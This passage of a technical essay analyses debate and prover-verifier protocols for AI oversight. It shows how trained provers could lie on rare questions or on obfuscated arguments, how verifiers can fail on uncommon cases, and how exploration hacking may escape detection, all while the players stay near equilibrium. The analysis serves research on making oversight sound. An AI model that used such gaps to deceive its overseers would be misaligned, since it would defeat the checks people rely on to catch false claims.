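| 10 | 5 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The second limit is always 51 times the first. In every row except the top one, training that leaves each player within 0.001 of optimal would be far too imprecise to rule out constant lying in this game. Even in the top row, it would be too imprecise for the theorem to apply.

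Brown-Cohen and colleagues recognize that a positive difference between the rewards for honesty and dishonesty isn't enough for efficient training. They point out that a challenger who picks subclaims at random already creates a difference of 1/qᵈ, where q is the number of subclaims per step, but a developer would have to run about qᵈ debates to see the challenger find the flaw once. Their protocol needs about ρᵈ debates, which is far fewer if ρ is much smaller than q. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, ρ and q are both 4, so the protocol has no such advantage.

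They also suggest that a developer can tell from the prover's average payoff whether training has succeeded, but this would take many debates. In the example, suppose a lying prover says "about right" in every round until the leaf and only then calls the estimator's probability too low. She gains 1/1,024 in almost every debate and loses nearly a full point about once in 1,024. Her average payoff is zero, but a run of 300 debates would show only gains three times out of four. Each gain is four times what an honest prover earns when the estimator is also honest.

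### What the estimator must be able to do

The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that the prover can't tell, on average, in which direction they are wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that such an estimator exists and bound his size relative to the prover's. They construct him by starting with uniform probabilities and correcting them whenever the prover can tell them apart from the truth.

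Nobody can carry out this construction, because each correction requires knowing the truth. The construction shows that a good estimator of limited size exists, but training would have to find it some other way. The estimator also has to respond to a particular prover, which is why the theorem concerns equilibria in which the prover commits first.

The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/κ². Since κ must shrink along with the reward for honesty, each additional level of the tree makes the bound at least 16 times larger when ρ is 4. The bound also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per step, because it contains the factor 2³ᵠ, which is 4,096 for four subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for 99.

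If the prover has no stable argument for a true answer, she may earn too little for being honest, which makes the protocol less useful. The protocol still doesn't reward her for lying, because the limit on what a dishonest prover can earn holds. Enough independent evidence for each claim can make an unstable argument stable, but the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent, so the developer has to establish that separately.

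### Choosing subclaims by their weight

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues replaces the estimator with a challenger who chooses subclaims at random, but not always with equal probability. It covers the same arguments as prover-estimator debate because ρ equals a known quantity called fractional block sensitivity.

The fractional block sensitivity is the smallest total weight the subclaims can have under two conditions. Each subclaim's weight must be zero or more, and the weights in any set of subclaims must add up to at least 1 if reversing the answers to all of them would overturn the conclusion.

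For example, suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it, and a debater says that 66 of them do. The debater would have to be wrong about at least 17 of the 66 to overturn the conclusion, so each can have a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. If the debater says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error overturns the conclusion, so each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, for a total of 50.

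At each level, the debater splits the current claim into subclaims and states an answer for each. The challenger adds up the subclaims' weights, and if the total exceeds an agreed limit ρ, the debater loses at once. Otherwise the challenger picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight, and the debate continues with that subclaim. At a leaf, the judge checks the debater's answer.

If the debater's conclusion is false, reversing her wrong answers would overturn it. Those answers have a combined weight of at least 1, and all her answers together weigh at most ρ, so the challenger picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ. This holds at every level, so a single run catches the lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. The challenger only needs to know how the conclusion depends on the answers, not which ones are wrong.

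The table gives this guaranteed probability for trees of depth 5 that have the same structure at every level.

| How a claim depends on its subclaims | ρ | Leaves | Chance of catching a lie in one run | Runs needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of 4 is enough, all 4 supposedly true | 1 | 1,024 | 100% | 1 |
| Majority of 99, 90 supposedly true | 2.2 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 51 | 233 |
| Majority of 99, 66 supposedly true | 3.9 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 882 | 4,060 |
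| All 4 must be true | 4 | 1,024 | 1 in 1,024 | 4,714 |
| Majority of 99, 50 supposedly true | 50 | 9.5 billion | 1 in 312.5 million | 1.4 billion |

Repetition is very efficient in the second and third rows, where the judge needs to check at most a few thousand of 9.5 billion leaves, but inefficient in the fourth. If the total weight were limited to 4, the debater in the last row would lose before the debate began, for making such a fragile argument.

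In the fourth row, all four subclaims have equal weight, so the protocol is the same as the random path at the start of this section. Honesty is a dominant strategy on every question under this protocol, because a debater with a suitable argument is certain to win by being honest. Yet she can lie on every question and still be within 0.001 of optimal. An honest challenger is guaranteed to defeat a false claim with overwhelming probability only after many repetitions. For the chance of missing a lie to shrink as questions get longer, the number of repetitions must be proportional to ρᵈ × log n, where n is the length of the question.

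This protocol gives a stronger guarantee than the earlier prover-estimator debate because it protects every question. Prover-estimator debate limits only the average share of wrong answers, so its errors could all fall on the same important kind of question. In a single run, though, both protocols allow constant lying at a tolerance that shrinks exponentially with depth.

### A limit for all such protocols

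Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this kind can do much better. They consider an argument in which every step has fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and no two leaves contain the same question for the judge. The judge and an honest challenger see the whole tree, work together and check at most m leaves, in any order and by any method.

However they choose the leaves, there is some set whose answers, if wrong, would overturn the conclusion, and they have at most an m/ρᵈ chance of checking any leaf in it. If they check none of those leaves, a false argument with its errors in that set looks exactly like a true one. The false argument's chance of winning is therefore at most m/ρᵈ lower than the true one's.

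Being right 99 percent of the time, whether the argument is true or false, requires checking at least 0.98 × ρᵈ leaves. When ρᵈ is 1,024, that is 1,004 leaves, while the protocol needs 4,714 runs. Better protocols could reduce the number of runs by a constant factor, but the number would still grow with depth.

The bound also limits how much suboptimality a protocol can tolerate. If an honest debater always wins and the judge and challenger check one leaf, the penalty for lying is at most 1/ρᵈ. The random path through the tree of 1,024 leaves achieves this maximum.

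The proof treats human judgment as a black box, so the debaters can learn what the judge would say about a leaf only by asking about that leaf. Some famous results on interactive proofs get around such limits by using the inner workings of the computation they check. Li and colleagues doubt that this would work for human judgment, since it would essentially require reading the code behind that judgment. They leave open whether some weaker assumption about the judge would be enough.

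### Writing out the whole argument

The lower bound counts every leaf that the judge or the challenger checks. If the challenger can predict what the judge would say, he can check all the leaves himself and leave only one for the judge. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* uses this idea.

In its simplest version, the prover writes out every step of the argument, the challenger points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. In the tree of 1,024 leaves, the challenger would read all of them, find the false one and show it to the judge. A prover who lies always loses, so the margin is 1 instead of 1/1,024, although the judge still checks only one leaf. The honest side wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

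Human judgments are rarely so clear-cut, and another version of the protocol allows for this. For example, a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn should leave out studies with clear flaws. The prover states how likely a person is to find a given study clearly flawed, say 3/4. If the challenger objects, human raters assess the study, and the prover wins if the share who call it clearly flawed is close enough to 3/4.

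In this version, the judge accepts a true claim with probability at least 0.6 and a false one with probability at most 0.4. If a model can choose which answer to defend and has a suitable argument for the correct one, lying lowers the probability that the judge accepts its answer by at least 0.2, however long the argument is. A tolerance of 0.01 then allows lies on at most 5 percent of questions, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict lowers this limit further.

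Sensitivity still matters, but it now affects the number of human judgments instead of the margin. Suppose a small change in how likely people are to give each answer can change the probability of the final conclusion by at most K times as much. The number of judgments needed to settle an objection then grows with K², but for a given K it does not grow with the length of the argument. With the constants in the published protocol, the number is about 20 million even when K is 1, though a computer-checked version uses different constants.

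The main drawback is that the prover must write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. This is feasible for 1,024 leaves but much harder for 9.5 billion. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post about this work, explains that such an argument may be far longer than the model's own reasoning. If a model has learned shortcuts that let it solve a problem in 1,000 steps, and each step takes 1,000 steps to explain to a person, the complete argument has a million steps.

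In a compromise described in the post, the prover writes out its own 1,000 steps, the challenger picks one, and the prover explains only that one. This takes 2,000 steps instead of a million. But if neither model can tell which of the 1,000 original steps is wrong, the challenger again has to guess, and catches the lie with probability 1/1,000.

The same compromise is possible in the tree of 1,024 leaves. The challenger guesses in the upper levels, and the prover then writes out everything below the claim those guesses lead to.

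| Levels at which the challenger guesses | Leaves the prover writes out | Chance of catching a lie |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.016 |
| 2 | 64 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 256 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 |

The chance of catching a lie is always the number of written leaves divided by 1,024, the maximum the lower bound allows. If training can only get the debaters to within 0.01 of optimal, the prover must write out at least 16 leaves for the margin to exceed this tolerance. To limit lies to 4 percent of questions, she must write out 256 leaves.

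## Approximate equilibria between a prover and a verifier

In the debate protocols above, the judge follows fixed rules and only the debaters learn. In a prover-verifier game, the verifier learns too, so a false claim can succeed because the verifier never learned to reject it. Since the game isn't zero-sum, the bounds for zero-sum games don't apply, and much depends on how the designer defines the verifier's loss.

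### Who chooses a strategy first

In the game by Anil and colleagues, the verifier states a probability that the answer is yes. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer. That loss is zero if the verifier was certain and right, 0.69 if it said one half, and infinite if it was certain and wrong. The prover's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the verifier gave to yes, whatever the correct answer is.

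A strategy here specifies how a network behaves on every possible question. Anil and colleagues compare eight versions of the game, which differ in who chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the question.

| Version | Is every complete and sound protocol an equilibrium? | Is every equilibrium complete and sound? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once, then see the question | Yes | No | The verifier ignores the prover |
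| The verifier chooses first and sees the question later (two versions) | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| The prover chooses first, and both see the question at the end | No | No | The prover hides what it knows |
| The verifier sees the question before choosing (four versions) | No | No | The verifier needs no proof |

A verifier that sees the question before choosing a strategy can adopt the rule "always yes" or "always no", whichever is right, so it has no use for proofs.

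If the prover chooses first, it does best to send messages that reveal nothing. Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time. If the messages reveal the truth, the verifier is certain of no in the other half of cases, where the prover's loss is infinite. If they reveal nothing, the verifier always assigns yes a probability of one half, and the prover's loss is 0.69. This advantage comes from the logarithm in the prover's loss. If the prover's payoff were the average probability of yes, both strategies would earn one half.

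A verifier that chooses first can commit to accepting only sound proofs. The prover's best response is then to supply a sound proof whenever one exists, which gives the verifier zero loss. Any other rule leaves the verifier with some loss, so every exact equilibrium of this version is complete and sound. This result assumes that the verifier can choose a perfect rule.

### A verifier that ignores the prover

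When both players choose at once, the protocol can fail even in an exact equilibrium, as a simplified version of an example by Anil and colleagues shows. A card shows 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier must say whether it shows 1. Only the prover sees the card, which it can reveal or hide but not fake. The prover's payoff, listed first, is the share of yes answers, and the verifier's is the share of correct answers.

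| | Say yes only to a revealed 1 | Ignore the prover and guess |
|---|---|---|
| **Reveal the card** | 50%, 100% | 50%, 50% |
| **Hide the card** | 0%, 50% | 50%, 50% |

The top left cell is an exact equilibrium, and its protocol is complete and sound. The bottom right cell is also an exact equilibrium, because the verifier is right half the time whatever it says while the card is hidden, and the prover can't change the share of yes answers by revealing the card while the verifier guesses. Both would have to change strategy together to reach the better equilibrium.

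The bad equilibrium disappears if the verifier commits first to saying yes only when the prover reveals a 1, because the prover then gains by revealing the card. Training can also escape it. Anil and colleagues prove that gradient descent finds the good protocol in a game of this kind if the prover starts by revealing the card some of the time, the verifier learns faster than the prover, and a small penalty discourages overconfidence. In their experiments, updating the verifier several times per prover update helped stop the verifier from ignoring the messages early on.

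### Why the exact results don't carry over

Other researchers have proved similar results for richer games. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a prover writes out solutions to grade-school math problems. It is instructed to be either helpful (convincing and correct) or sneaky (convincing and wrong), and a verifier judges whether each solution is correct. The paper proves that exact equilibria in which the verifier leads correspond to complete and sound protocols, provided the prover can use any deterministic strategy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proves a similar result for a game in which a translator presents another model's solution to the verifier.

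In the games of Anil and Kirchner and their colleagues, the verifier's loss is an average over questions. If the average is zero, the verifier makes no mistake on any question that has positive probability, so exact equilibrium guarantees soundness on each of them. An average loss of 0.01 gives no such guarantee, because all the mistakes may fall on one kind of question.

Both groups recognize that their systems will not reach exact equilibrium. Anil and colleagues call for more work on approximate equilibria and warn that a system deployed before it reaches equilibrium could behave unexpectedly. Kirchner and colleagues look only for an approximate local equilibrium. They want the helpful prover to be correct with high probability and the verifier to withstand a limited set of attacks.

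### Equilibria of a game with worst-case losses

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, start from protocols that make errors. Let c be the completeness error, the highest probability with which the verifier rejects any true claim that the prover defends. Let s be the soundness error, the highest probability with which any prover can get any false claim accepted. They call a protocol valid if

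c + s < 1.

This is a weak requirement. A verifier that decides by tossing a fair coin has c = s = 1/2 and just misses it. A verifier that accepts every true claim and accepts false claims with probability up to 0.9 meets it. Repetition can make such a protocol useful. If the verifier accepts a claim only when all of 44 independent runs accept it, the soundness error falls below 0.01.

When errors are possible, even exact equilibrium under an average logarithmic loss no longer corresponds to validity. In an example by Hammond and Adam-Day, the verifier accepts every true claim and accepts false ones with probability at most 5/8, so the protocol is valid. But it is not an equilibrium, because on one false claim the prover sends a message that succeeds with probability 3/8 when another would succeed with probability 5/8. Hammond and Adam-Day also argue that an equilibrium need not be valid,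 because a verifier that minimizes its average loss may do worse on other questions to get a very common one right.

Their own protocol lets the verifier question the prover over several rounds, and it replaces the average loss with worst-case losses. The verifier's loss is its error probability on the worst true claim plus its error probability on the worst false claim. The prover's loss is the first probability minus the second, because the prover's task is to get the verifier to accept every claim.

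Their main theorem is that a pair of strategies is a valid protocol if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads. The two players can have different tolerances, unlike in the definition by Brown-Cohen and colleagues.

The link between tolerance and error is easiest to see if we judge each rule against a prover that responds optimally. Such a prover makes true and false claims as convincing as it can, so it produces the lowest c and the highest s that the rule allows. Let m be the lowest total that any rule achieves against it. If both players have a tolerance of ε, the verifier's rule allows a total of at most m + ε. The actual prover may defend true claims less well than the optimal one, but this can add at most ε to c. No prover can raise s. Therefore

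c + s ≤ m + 2ε.

If m is 0.1 and the tolerance is 0.01, the two errors add up to at most 0.12, and no prover can get any false claim accepted with probability above 0.11. These bounds hold for approximate play because the verifier's loss consists of the errors the designer wants to limit. With an average loss, the same argument limits only the average errors.

The tolerances in the published theorem are much larger. Hammond and Adam-Day set the prover's tolerance at 1 minus the verifier's lowest loss in any valid protocol. If that loss is 0.1, the prover's tolerance is 0.9, on a scale from −1 to 1. An approximate equilibrium in this sense can be far from optimal play, which fits the weak definition of validity.

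These large tolerances can also make the published definition rank a perfect verifier equal to one that tosses a coin. If a perfect protocol exists, the prover's tolerance is 1, so never offering a proof is an acceptable response. The definition judges each verifier by the worst acceptable response. Against a prover that offers no proofs, a verifier that accepts only valid proofs rejects every true claim and has a loss of 1, the same as a coin toss. If no verifier can do better without help, the two are ranked equally, although only the perfect verifier can be part of a valid protocol. Judging verifiers against an optimal prover, as in the bound above, avoids this problem.

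The theorem also assumes that a valid protocol exists for the players. This assumption fails if the verifier can't check the proofs. *Trust but Verify* (2026) reports such a case with language models as prover and verifier. The gap in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers collapsed on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, because the verifier lacked the knowledge to check the answers.

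### Finding the worst question

Developers normally train on an average loss over a sample of questions, and the sample may not contain the worst one. Hammond and Adam-Day give conditions under which a low average error guarantees a low error on the worst question. Roughly, the verifier's error must change gradually between similar questions, so that many questions are nearly as bad as the worst one. For example, if at least 5 percent of questions have an error probability within 0.1 of the worst, an average error of 0.01 means the worst is at most 0.01/0.05 + 0.1, or 0.3.

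Computer programs are unlikely to meet this condition, because changing a few characters can turn a correct program into a faulty one.

Hammond and Adam-Day's other approach adds a third player, an adversary, that picks the true claim and the false claim on which the verifier is most likely to err. The verifier's loss depends only on those two claims. They prove that the approximate equilibria of this game match those of the game with worst-case losses, but the proof gives the adversary a tolerance of zero, so it must achieve its best payoff exactly. If the adversary falls short by 0.05, the verifier's loss in the game can be up to 0.05 below its worst-case loss. An adversary that overlooks a whole kind of question may miss a loss of 1.

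A developer can also avoid the problem by not training the verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) examines whether the guarantees in earlier work limit false acceptance for every prover or only the average error over tasks. It describes a method by Amit and colleagues that trains a prover to convince a fixed verifier specified by hand. The verifier must be sound against every prover, and only the prover's success in convincing it is averaged. The method works only for tasks where someone can write down such a verifier.

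### What trained provers and verifiers achieved

Anil and colleagues tested soundness by freezing a trained verifier, then either training the prover further or directly searching for the message most likely to make the verifier accept. In the task of finding a colored plus sign in an image, the verifier rejected every false case from the further-trained prover, and the direct search fooled it about 1 percent of the time. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover accepted every false case. These results come from the best of four training runs, at the point where the frozen verifier did best. Anil and colleagues note that a verifier might still accept false proofs that are hard to find.

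Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on two tasks. In the simpler one, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs had the same structure. They used 10,000 pairs of graphs and gave the verifier a smaller network than the prover. With their protocol, the verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. It did not improve with the single-message protocol of Anil and colleagues, with debate or with a version that has two separate provers. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the difference mainly to the task, which a verifier that can ask questions can solve by picking a random point in one graph and asking the prover for the matching point in the other.

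The harder task was to decide whether a Python program met its description. The data came from 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct program and a copy into which a language model had inserted a subtle bug. The median bug changed seven characters. GPT-4o was the prover, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini the verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned both models over eight rounds on the conversations in which the models had earned a reward. Every protocol did at least modestly better than a verifier trained alone. The single-prover and two-prover versions of their own protocol improved the verifier's accuracy most, by around 11 percent.

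To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the verifier ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which it was wrong every time. Most protocols had far fewer such programs than the verifier trained alone, and the two-prover version had the fewest. Debate did less well at first because the verifier rejected too many programs. It's easier to argue that a program has one flaw than that it has none. They then replaced the verifier's guess with the correct answer in a share of the training conversations that fell from 80 percent to zero. This improved the worst-case results of every protocol, and debate did particularly well, but the effect on average accuracy was small and mixed.

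The experiments do not yet match the theorem. In the programming task, the verifier earned a reward for a correct verdict, and a prover earned one when the verifier gave the verdict that prover had argued for, right or wrong. Neither reward depended on the worst-case loss. The ten-run test covers only programs in the sample and only the prover the developers trained, whereas soundness concerns every prover. It also misses many bad cases, since a program on which the verifier errs 90 percent of the time still gets at least one correct verdict in 65 percent of such tests. Hammond and Adam-Day acknowledge that they did not use the more advanced training methods suggested by their theory. In their 2025 slides on *Neural Interactive Proofs*, they explain that the equilibria are hard to reach because these are Stackelberg equilibria over worst-case losses.

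### A verifier that is right 99.8 percent of the time

Suppose a verifier checks 5,000 correct programs and 5,000 faulty ones, twenty of which fail only on February 29. With the prover's help, the verifier accepts every correct program. It rejects almost every faulty one, whatever the prover says, but it accepts all twenty leap-day programs whenever the prover claims to have tested every date.

The verifier is wrong on 20 of 10,000 programs, an average error of 0.002. Switching to a perfect rule would therefore gain it only 0.002. The prover already gets a yes wherever this verifier can be made to give one, so it has nothing to gain by changing its strategy. The profile is an epsilon-equilibrium with a tolerance of 0.002, and remains one if the verifier commits first.

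The logarithmic loss of Anil and colleagues penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, but a tolerance of 0.01 can still allow them. If the verifier is 99 percent confident in each of the twenty wrong answers and makes no other errors, its average loss is 0.0092.

Its worst-case loss is 1, the same as a coin toss, because it accepts some false claims with certainty. The protocol isn't valid. An adversary that knew about the leap-day programs would pick one, but a random test of 500 programs has a 37 percent chance of including none of them.

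The verifier's average loss stays low only because the prover can't choose the programs. If the prover wrote them, it could put a leap-day fault in every faulty program, and the verifier would accept them all, raising its average error to one half. Judging a verifier against an optimal prover therefore exposes weaknesses that an unusual kind of proof can exploit on many questions, but not weaknesses confined to rare questions.

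Another verifier might err with probability 0.01 on every program, independently on each run. Its average error is five times that of the leap-day verifier, but its worst-case loss is only 0.02. If these two rules were the only ones available, the leap-day verifier would be the exact optimum under average error. But a majority vote over three runs would cut the error rate of the verifier with independent errors to about 0.03 percent, while the leap-day verifier would accept the same twenty programs every time.

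## Which kind of approximate equilibrium training can deliver

A verifier that fails only on leap-day programs is within 0.002 of optimal, so training on its average error does little to correct the failure. Whether trained systems end up in such a profile depends on what training guarantees, and the strongest general guarantees concern regret. A player's regret is the extra payoff it would have received in past play by always using the best single strategy in hindsight.

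### From low regret to approximate equilibrium

Suppose two players play a zero-sum game T times and change their strategies as they learn. Let a be player 1's average payoff, and let r₁ and r₂ be the players' average regrets, meaning total regret divided by T. Let x̄ be the average of player 1's strategies over the T rounds, and ȳ the same average for player 2.

By the definition of regret, the best fixed strategy would have earned player 1 an average of a + r₁ against everything player 2 did. Facing his strategies one after another gives the same average as facing their mix, so she can earn at most a + r₁ against ȳ. Likewise, player 2 can't hold x̄ below a − r₂. When x̄ meets ȳ, player 1 therefore earns at least a − r₂, and by switching she can gain at most

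(a + r₁) − (a − r₂) = r₁ + r₂.

The same limit holds for player 2, so the averaged strategies are an epsilon-equilibrium whose tolerance is the sum of the average regrets. In *The Hidden Game Problem*, Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan (2025) credit Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire with showing in 1999 that this kind of learning converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games.

### More arguments than anyone can list

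Good learning rules have an average regret of the order of √(ln N / T) after T rounds with N strategies. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* counts every possible message in a debate as a strategy, so messages of 1,000 binary digits give 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Because the formula uses only the logarithm of N, an average regret of 0.01 would take only about 7 million debates, and 0.001 would take about 700 million, ignoring constant factors.

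The larger obstacle is computation, since no learner can update a separate probability for each of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages. *Playing Large Games* therefore assumes an oracle, a procedure that finds the best response to the opponent's past moves. If the player always played that response, an opponent in matching pennies could predict it and win every round. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before it picks the best response, the player becomes hard to predict, and regret falls to the usual order with one oracle call per round.

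But assuming access to the oracle ignores the hardest part of debate training. Finding the best reply to an obfuscated argument might require factoring a number that nobody knows how to factor.

Buzaglo and colleagues make the search easier by assuming that a hidden set of r strategies always earns at least 1 and that all others earn at most some amount below 1, such as 0.5. The hidden set is meant to represent the few messages that are grammatical and relevant. Their algorithm keeps a short list of candidates and expands it with best responses, which all belong to the hidden set. The computation per round doesn't depend on N, although the algorithm still needs an oracle.

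If the hidden set exists, the algorithm also achieves low swap regret, which measures what a player could have gained by consistently replacing each strategy she used with another. The bound on total swap regret is on the order of √(T × r³ × ln r), where T is the number of rounds and r is the number of good strategies. By this bound, an average of 0.01 per round takes about 23 million rounds with 10 good strategies and 69 trillion with 1,000.

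The assumption helps a learner avoid nonsense, but not necessarily dishonesty. If the hidden set contained exactly the honest arguments, its advantage of at least 0.5 would mean that near-optimal debaters rarely lie. But a relevant lie with one false leaf among 1,024 loses only 0.001, so it can't belong to a group of strategies that always earn much less. Buzaglo and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption may be too restrictive outside debate and that nobody has yet scaled the algorithm to language models.

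### The average strategy and the final model

The regret guarantee covers the average of all strategies used in training, which can differ greatly from the final ones. In matching pennies, suppose player 1 wins when the choices match, and whoever loses a round switches between heads and tails for the next. Over time each player chooses heads half the time, which matches the equilibrium, but an opponent who knows the rule can predict every choice.

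| Round | Player 1 | Player 2 | Who loses and switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Player 2 |
| 2 | Heads | Tails | Player 1 |
| 3 | Tails | Tails | Player 2 |
| 4 | Tails | Heads | Player 1 |

The cycle then repeats. Each player wins half the rounds, and always choosing the same side would also have won half, so neither has any regret. Their average strategies are the exact equilibrium. But whenever training stops, each player is left with a fixed choice, and the loser could win every time by switching. If a win counts 1 and a loss 0, the final pair of strategies is an approximate equilibrium only with a tolerance of at least 1.

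Similarly, a prover might lie throughout the last 2 percent of training because the challenger has stopped checking. Averaged over training, the prover lies 2 percent of the time, but the final version always lies. A developer could deploy the average by saving many versions of the model and picking one at random for each question, but would then sometimes use early, less capable versions.

Developers might not deploy either player. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), they currently use self-play mainly to generate training data for weaker models. In that case, a guarantee about the players does not directly apply to the model that learns from their transcripts.

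### Games that are not zero-sum

In other games, low regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a joint pattern of play in which no player would gain by committing to one fixed strategy in advance. The pattern may depend on correlation between the players' actions.

For example, a prover and a verifier each choose between two message formats. Both earn 1 if they both choose format A, 3 if they both choose format B, and nothing if they differ. Suppose they alternate between A and B together, earning an average of 2. Either player would have earned 0.5 by always choosing A against the other's past choices, and 1.5 by always choosing B, so neither has any regret. But if each now chooses independently, with equal probability of A and B, both earn an average of only 1, and either could earn 1.5 by always choosing B. These average strategies are therefore an approximate equilibrium only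 if the tolerance is at least 0.5, even though the players had no regret.

*Playing Large Games* states that coarse correlated equilibria are always Nash equilibria in zero-sum games. This is true of the players' average strategies, but not necessarily of their joint play. For example, if two players always tie at rock-paper-scissors and use each move a third of the time, their joint play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, but a player who knew the pattern could win every round.

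### Silence across debates and within one debate

Low regret rules out some of the approximate equilibria described earlier. One is the equilibrium in which two debaters with memory stay silent, which requires a tolerance of only 0.005 per debate over 200 debates.

Regret is much larger, because it compares a debater's earnings with what a fixed choice would have earned against the moves her opponent actually made. Her opponent was silent 200 times, so always objecting would have earned 200 points, and her average regret is 1. A debater who learns to keep this regret low will not stay silent for long. Similarly, a low-regret player will not keep cooperating in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting against an opponent who always cooperated would have earned 2 more per round.

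This protection disappears when the silence occurs within a single debate of 200 turns and the learner treats a whole policy as one strategy. The opponent's policy includes the threat to object, so no other policy would have gained more than 1 point per debate, or 0.005 per turn, and regret is as small as the tolerance.

### Average reward and rare questions

Prover-estimator debate and the safety case by Buhl and colleagues both measure a debater's performance by its expected payoff over all questions, which is the permissive, ex ante kind of measure. If one question in 1,000 is about flaws in a safety test, a model that loses every debate on those questions lowers its expected payoff by at most 0.001.

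The same applies to rare positions within a debate when the only reward is the final verdict. A developer can get closer to the contemporaneous measure by starting some debates from positions that the models rarely reach, or by including more of the rare questions. If questions about safety tests make up a tenth of the training data, losing on all of them lowers the average reward by 0.1. But the developer has to know which questions and positions to add.

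A protocol that makes honesty a dominant strategy doesn't remove this problem, because lying on a rare kind of question still lowers a player's average payoff only slightly. Li and colleagues claim that training for a dominant strategy is much more stable and tractable than training for a Stackelberg equilibrium. This is plausible, because a player with a dominant strategy doesn't have to adapt when its opponent's strategy changes.

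### Searching for a better response

To estimate the tolerance that a trained pair needs, a developer can freeze one debater and train the other further. If the retrained debater's win rate rises by 0.02, the original pair needs a tolerance of at least 0.02. If the win rate doesn't rise, a better strategy may still exist that the extra training didn't find, so this method gives only a lower bound.

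Buhl and colleagues suggest a test of this kind for exploration hacking. The developer freezes the prover and continues training the estimator. If the prover's reward doesn't fall much, they count this as evidence that it wasn't avoiding good strategies. But a dishonest prover would also pass if nobody could find the flaw in its arguments, or if the estimator was avoiding the strategies that would expose it. Buhl and colleagues also suggest sampling many replies from a trusted model and keeping the best, which again gives a lower bound on what better exploration could achieve.

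An upper bound has to come from a proof or from the rules of the game. A debater that already wins 99.9 percent of its debates can't raise its win probability by more than 0.001. But its opponent wins only 0.1 percent and may have a lot to gain, so this argument can't give a small bound for both debaters.

### How many debates reveal a gap of 0.001

A small gain can be hard to distinguish from chance. The table shows roughly how many debates a developer needs to run with each of two strategies to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of 0.001 between them, with the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm.

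| Win rates compared | Debates with each strategy |
|---|---|
| 50.0% and 50.1% | 3.9 million |
| 89.9% and 90.0% | 1.4 million |
| 98.9% and 99.0% | 160,000 |
| 99.9% and 100% | 1,600 |

The last row is so low because one loss is enough to show that a strategy isn't perfect, provided the judge never makes mistakes. With win rates near one half, the comparison would take about 650 working years at ten minutes of human judging per debate, so the developer would need a simulated judge.

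Testing both strategies on the same questions reduces the number needed. If the verdicts differ on only 1 percent of questions, about 78,000 questions are enough. But halving the tolerance quadruples the number. At the tolerance of 0.000005 in the earlier example of prover-estimator debate, comparing win rates near one half would take about 160 billion debates with each strategy. The payoffs in that protocol can vary less than wins and losses, which would reduce the number, but it would still be very large.

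Noise can also make a search appear to succeed. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 strategies in 10,000 debates each, and every strategy has a true win rate of 50 percent. The best will win about 51.6 percent of its debates by chance. The developer has to test it again in new debates before treating its margin above 50 percent as a lower bound on the tolerance.

### Learning from verdicts alone

The regret guarantees above assume that a debater can find out, at least through an oracle, how other arguments would have scored. In practice, the debater gets one verdict per debate from a judge whose standards it has to learn. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies this learning problem.

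In each round, a proposer answers a yes-or-no question and exchanges arguments with a responder. A verifier then gives a verdict. The debaters know the set of possible verifiers but not which one they face, and they never see the correct answer. A wrong answer from the proposer counts as a mistake.

Lechner and colleagues call a round irrefutable if the proposer gives the correct answer and its arguments would win against any reply. The responder can't avoid losing such rounds, so they define its regret as its losses in all other rounds. The proposer's regret includes all of its losses, because a proposer that knew the verifier would never lose. These regrets compare each debater with a perfectly informed one instead of with the best fixed strategy in hindsight.

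The number of mistakes is then at most the sum of the two regrets. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 rounds are irrefutable, and of the other 100, the proposer loses 60 and the responder loses 40. Mistakes can occur only in those 100 rounds, so there are at most 100 mistakes, which is the sum of the regrets.

This bound doesn't include a margin, because a responder that misses a refutation has a regret of 1 no matter how well the proposer hid the flaw. In the tree with 1,024 leaves, a challenger who guesses would have a regret of almost 1 for every lie. The bound is therefore of little use for debates in which neither side can find the flaw.

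### When the debaters pursue the wrong objective

Lechner and colleagues also show that a proposer can win every round while always being wrong. In their example, the question is always the same and there are two possible arguments. One always leads to the correct verdict. With the other, the verifier accepts whatever the responder says.

A responder that minimizes its worst-case number of losses has no reason to object, because it loses every round against a perfect proposer anyway, so it may always agree. With probability 1/4, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the weak argument. It then wins every round, so it never changes and is always wrong. If the responder minimizes its regret instead, it always objects, and the proposer finds the right answer after an average of 1.5 losses.

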